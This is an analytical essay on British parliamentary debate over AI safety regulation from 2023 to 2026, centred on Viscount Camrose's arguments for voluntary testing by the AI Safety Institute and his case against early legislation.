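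UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) confirms that attendance exceeded the plan and included civil society. The archbishop's fear that the summit would be a gathering for business leaders was therefore too pessimistic, though he had reason for it. Camrose acknowledged criticism that most of the AI companies present were large, and explained that these companies were closest to producing frontier models. He had told City A.M. that he would "absolutely hate" to see the big laboratories capture regulation. The archbishop had also wanted civil society to help build an ethical framework for regulation, and an invitation to a two-day discussion of frontier risk fell well short of that.

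### From Seoul to Paris

Camrose was still the minister when preparations began for the next summit, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea in May 2024. In April he gave the Lords another departmental statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, which presented Seoul as a place to take the work further.

Labour was in power by the Paris summit of February 2025. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China signed the leaders' declaration, while the United States and Britain declined. In July, the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked why Britain had refused to join 61 countries in signing a text intended to make AI safe, open and trustworthy. Baroness Twycross (2025) replied that the government agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. But she said the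 declaration did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

Britain's complaint about clarity is hard to reconcile with its pride in the Bletchley Declaration, which also lacked practical detail. Its security objection is stronger, since dangerous AI capabilities were the reason for holding the first summit. The Paris summit showed that China's participation did not guarantee a common position, even between Britain and France.

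### The question of 26 January 2026

In July 2023 Lord Browne asked how Sunak could shape an international framework when Britain's own was "still largely hypothetical" (Hansard (2023)). Other peers doubted whether Britain had the standing to bring other countries together. Camrose answered them by pointing to the coming summit. He raised similar doubts from the opposition front bench two and a half years later.

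In his speech of 8 January 2026, Viscount Camrose called for international co-ordination. He complained that the bodies working on safety standards had too little co-ordination or impact "to provide much reassurance", and said that Britain had an "unrealised opportunity" to lead (Parallel Parliament). On 26 January, he told the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, that regulation of superintelligent AI would have to be global because research could happen effectively anywhere. He asked whether Britain was taking full advantage of its "considerable convening power", and whether political uncertainty that had emerged over the weekend might weaken that power (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

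Lloyd cited recent trade deals and relationships with the EU, the United States, India and France that included discussions on AI. She added that Britain co-ordinated an international network on the science of testing advanced models. She did not address the political uncertainty. Trade deals are weak evidence that a government can bring rivals together on AI safety, though they show it can negotiate. The network is better but narrower evidence. When Lloyd described its ten members three days later, she named the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not China.

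Camrose did not mention China in his question either, although its participation was the obvious test of whether regulation could be global. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe raised the subject on 23 June 2026. He told Lloyd that any international agreement depended on the Chinese being willing to join, and on the Americans, who seemed to prefer leading the world to regulating with it. He also asked what the government meant by British sovereignty in AI. Lloyd answered the question about sovereignty (Hansard).

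## State testing of models and the case against early legislation

Camrose told peers that the state would test frontier models itself, before and after release, with the companies' consent. Britain could start this without a global agreement, and had begun before the summit. In a written answer of 28 September 2023, published in Hansard, he said that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to give the Frontier AI Taskforce "deep access" to their models. He added that the taskforce was not competing with the companies to build models.

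By the time Camrose appeared before the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. He said its purposes were to evaluate the risks of frontier systems, carry out or support basic safety research, and exchange information at home and abroad. The institute was about a month old, so he could report little beyond recruitment, preparations for the next summit and early work with other countries. Sam Cannicott, one of his officials, said it was needed because the task of working out what frontier models could do, and what harm might follow, "really only sits in the hands of industry", and the government wanted an independent view.

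That is a good reason to have such a body, since a company has an interest in finding its own product safe. But the institute had no power to obtain a model, or to stop its release if it found the model dangerous.

### What the companies had agreed to

HLWS22 reports near the top a "joint agreement" that frontier models would undergo safety tests before and after release. The details it gives further down are weaker. Countries committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop "appropriate" state-led evaluation, and companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models (UK Parliament).

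The first qualifier lets each government decide how much to do. "Appropriate" leaves open who chooses the tests, and an independent tester need not be a state, so a company could hire a private firm and still meet its commitment. The statement's closest thing to a promise to Britain is its welcome for commitments from "companies in attendance" to let the institute test before deployment. It does not name the companies or specify how much time or access the testers would have.

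Camrose left out the qualifiers when he spoke to the committee. He said the largest AI companies had all agreed, "voluntarily and uniquely to us", to "hand over" both their models and their safety plans so that the government could evaluate them. "Hand over" goes well beyond HLWS22, and "uniquely" is hard to reconcile with it, since HLWS22 also welcomes the companies' commitments to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one.

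Before the summit, at the government's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published policies on how they managed the risks of their models. On 14 November, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked whether the law should make developers publish the data and intellectual property they train on. Camrose cited the companies' policies in reply, saying they would contribute to "what we might call a race to the top", in which companies compete on safety (Hansard). He said the government was still considering whether to put such practices into regulation.

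This did not answer Holmes, who had asked about training data. Publishing the policies lets outsiders compare companies and hold them to their commitments, but each company wrote its own policy and could rewrite it. Competition improves safety only if customers can tell which models are safer and care enough to choose them.

### The claims about money and expertise

On 24 October Camrose told peers that the government spent more on AI safety than "any other Government of any country" and had assembled the greatest concentration of expertise "anywhere" (Hansard). He gave no figures for other countries. The spending claim is plausible given the £100 million for the taskforce and the £400 million he later cited for the institute. However, most of the £400 million was for future years and depended on the institute continuing to show its value. Governments also have no common way of counting AI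 safety spending. The claim about expertise was too strong, since "anywhere" includes the AI companies, and Cannicott told the committee a month later that only those companies were evaluating frontier models.

On 4 December, Baroness Stuart of Edgbaston, the First Civil Service Commissioner, asked whether the government would have the skills to regulate AI. According to Hansard, Camrose replied that when the taskforce began, senior officials had "three years of PhD-level experience in AI safety" between them, and that "that number is now 150". He was more careful than before in comparing Britain with other countries, saying only that it "probably" had the greatest concentration of researchers working for any government.

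The figure is a combined total of the researchers' years of experience, so fifty people with three years each would reach it. Camrose gave no source or breakdown. The figure most likely came from the taskforce's progress reports that autumn, which added up years in the same way but described them as experience in frontier AI, which is not necessarily experience in safety. The team did grow, though it started with about one person.

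It also only partly answered Stuart. The new researchers' job was to evaluate models, while existing bodies such as the competition and data protection authorities were responsible for regulation. A week earlier, the Bishop of Leeds had told Camrose that regulators claimed they could deal with whatever was coming but admitted they had no idea what it was.

### The argument for waiting

Camrose never set out his whole case against early legislation in one answer, but it can be put together from several:

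1. Good law requires an understanding of the technology's risks and benefits.
2. Nobody yet has that understanding of frontier AI.
3. Testing and the State of the Science report will provide it.
4. Parliament should therefore wait, and rely in the meantime on existing regulators and voluntary agreements.

In June, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, asked how Camrose could reconcile a "tentative and voluntary" White Paper with Sunak's view that unregulated AI posed an existential threat, and whether "a screeching U-turn" was coming. Camrose rejected the word "tentative" and said the White Paper was meant to avoid duplicating regulators' work, avoid singling out technologies that would soon change, and stay agile (Parallel Parliament). In October, Clement-Jones quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies.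 Camrose replied that premature rules would create "unnecessary friction for businesses" or fail to protect people from dangers nobody had noticed yet.

Friction is a real drawback, but the second half of the reply is weaker, because a law that misses some dangers is usually still better than no law, unless it makes people complacent. Camrose also did not address the point behind the U-turn question. Agility works well when a government can learn from its mistakes and correct them, but Sunak was worried about a mistake that nobody could correct.

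Lord Bassam of Brighton, for Labour, challenged the case against early legislation on 14 November. He argued that the United States and the EU were moving ahead, so they evidently thought they knew enough to start. He said a Labour government would act swiftly to put checks on frontier companies, and asked Camrose to commit to a bill. Camrose replied that the government was "by no means anti legislation", only against legislation written before "fully understanding" the technology. He called this a widely shared view and said Britain was closely aligned with the Americans.

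Full understanding is far too high a standard for legislating, since Parliament regulates medicines and banks and has never fully understood either. The claim of alignment was weakest on the point Bassam had raised. President Biden's executive order, signed two weeks earlier, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, while Britain had no such requirement.

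The third step depended on the State of the Science report. According to HLWS22, leading academics and an advisory panel from the participating countries would help Bengio to "collate and distil" the latest research. Camrose told Bassam that this would allow "evidence-based legislation" to follow "as necessary". Such a review can establish what scientists agree on, but it cannot produce new evidence. The institute's tests could, though only on models the companies chose to supply. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, saw this limitation and asked whether the coming data protection bill would give independent researchers access to data, and Camrose promised to write to her.

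Nobody in government said how much evidence would be enough. When a peer asked about the criteria for a planned series of tests that new AI laws would have to meet, the department replied in writing that "we need to understand the issues first" (UK Parliament) and listed no criteria. Without criteria, the government can repeat the argument for waiting whatever the evidence shows. Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and a full one, renamed the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, but neither led to a British law on frontier AI.

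Lord Browne of Ladyton warned that British firms would end up following foreign rules. This bears on the last step because, if he was right, waiting would not leave things as they were. He also thought that a lack of rules at home might impede innovation by leaving firms uncertain. Camrose pointed to existing British laws and answered that British regulation would be "highly interoperable" with other countries'. The second point rather helps Browne's case, because a country that regulates last and wants its rules to fit everybody else's has less say over what the rules are.

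Browne raised the issue again on 4 December, calling the policy "masterly inactivity". Camrose said he would "regret a characterisation of AI regulation in this country as non-existent", though Browne had not quite said that. He added that the UK's regulatory model "puts us not behind anyone". He was right that regulators could already act against, say, a discriminatory recruitment tool, but none of them was responsible for deciding whether a frontier model was safe to release.

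### Yann LeCun and the aeroplanes of 1925

Clement-Jones also asked on 14 November whether Camrose was embarrassed that the government seemed to put regulating London's pedicabs ahead of regulating AI. Camrose said he was "not embarrassed in the slightest". He cited Yann LeCun, "one of the three godfathers of AI", who had said that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Camrose said people could more or less grasp in theory what AI might do, but lacked the evidence to regulate it properly.

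The other two godfathers, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and both disagreed with him. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper they had written with other scientists three weeks earlier, urged governments to oversee frontier developers and be ready to license the most capable models. Their position had not changed by June 2026, when Clement-Jones told peers that both were calling for binding regulation (Hansard (2026)). Camrose therefore quoted the only one of the three who agreed with him, a few minutes after citing Bengio's report as the reason to wait. Bengio did not think governments needed to wait for it. LeCun was also the chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the companies that any law would have covered. That doesn't make him wrong, but it was relevant to peers weighing his opinion.

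The comparison is also historically inaccurate. Britain began licensing commercial pilots and certifying the airworthiness of passenger aircraft in 1919, when officials knew very little about flight by later standards, and it revised the rules as aircraft changed. A fairer version of the argument is that nobody in 1925 could have written sensible rules for jets. That argument applies to AI systems that might one day escape human control, since none existed in 2023, but not to GPT-4, which already existed.

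### "Codified to make it non-voluntary"

On 24 October Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked about reports that the government wanted technology companies to agree voluntary guidelines at the summit, and why it was not seeking something more robust. Camrose replied that the voluntary agreement was an American one, secured by the White House. He said the government welcomed it, "although it needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary", and that the summit would discuss this.

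Minutes earlier he had told Clement-Jones that regulating AI would be premature because nobody understood it well enough. The two answers can be reconciled, because requiring a company to let somebody test its model takes much less knowledge of the risks than regulating what the model may do, and would help to supply that knowledge. But if Camrose meant this, his argument for waiting does not apply to a testing law, and Parliament could have passed one straight away. He never drew the distinction, and he was probably just speaking loosely under questioning.

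The summit made nothing compulsory, and by 28 November Camrose was defending voluntary testing on its merits. He told the committee that it allowed the government to "test and iterate" before choosing its interventions, and that it "brings the industry with us". Lizzie Greenhalgh, his other official, added that the institute could start work immediately instead of waiting for a bill. These are real advantages, particularly the last, but the government could have started testing by agreement while drafting a bill.

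The Bishop of Leeds asked what sanction a company would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said that the company might be breaking an existing rule and that, if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government had to regulate quickly. This was the closest he came to saying what would prompt the government to legislate. He also suspected that there would "inevitably come a point" when binding requirements applied, but he set no timeline.

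### Lord Holmes's bill

The Lords debated Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill at second reading on 22 March 2024. The bill would have put the White Paper's principles into statute, created a small AI authority to check whether existing regulators and laws were adequate, required businesses that use AI to have a responsible officer, and introduced labelling. Holmes asked what the government expected to know in twelve months that it did not already know (Hansard).

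Camrose expressed "reservations", the word ministers usually use to oppose a private member's bill. He said regulators could already act, the government was giving them £10 million to build their skills, and several would publish their AI plans by the end of April. He said a central team in his department could do the work of the proposed authority. He also argued that compulsory AI officers would be too burdensome until the government knew more, and that labelling technology was not ready.

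Camrose went further than he had in 2023 in two respects. He said that every country would need legislation once understanding of the risks from the most capable systems had "matured", and that the government expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to its principles, after a trial period without one. He did not say how anyone would know when that understanding had matured, and he did not answer Holmes's question about the twelve months.

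Camrose had a strong case on labelling, but his argument that too little was known about AI to legislate yet did not apply well to much of the bill. Lord Young of Cookham had singled out the authority's duty to look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities, and said it should be kept even if the rest of the bill was not. Looking for those gaps does not require an understanding of frontier AI, and Camrose said his own department would do it, but he objected to making it a legal duty.

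The bill had not become law by the general election in July. Labour came to power promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but did not introduce them. Holmes secured another debate on 4 June 2026, on whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill. Camrose did not speak, but Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, cited him in defence of the "period of non-statutory implementation". Lord Harper, another Conservative, wanted a short law giving regulators the duty that Camrose had expected to introduce two years earlier. When he asked why Labour had dropped its promise, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that AI had many uses and that regulators understood their own sectors. Her answer supports regulating a medical tool through the medicines regulator, but it has little bearing on whether somebody should inspect a general-purpose model before its release.

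### Law or agreement in 2026

Lloyd had better evidence for voluntary testing. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, pointed out that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing (Hansard). Companies had cooperated to a considerable extent without a law, as Camrose had told the committee they would.

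In May 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by press reports that the institute could not get access to some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models before deployment (WiredGov). In 2026 Tarassenko worried that ministers could shut the institute down or give it other work overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot for private members' bills.

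The arrangement came under much greater strain that autumn. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October, Butcher (2026), citing the Telegraph, wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

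So the institute regained its access through negotiation, but as of mid-November 2026 it had no legal right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relied on the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached much the same conclusion and listed the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The institute's website, which carries its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), describes it as a research organisation within the department.

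By the standard Camrose gave the Bishop of Leeds, a company's refusal to submit a model should have been evidence for legislating quickly. Ministers had not drawn that conclusion by October, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

Camrose's standard does not quite fit what happened, however, because he was thinking of a reluctant company, not an allied government blocking the test. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not compel the White House to permit the test, and a company caught between the two might release its model elsewhere first. That is a serious difficulty for anyone drafting such a law, and a reason to doubt that statutory powers alone would secure access. Camrose made a different objection in 2023, when he told peers that nobody yet knew enough to legislate.
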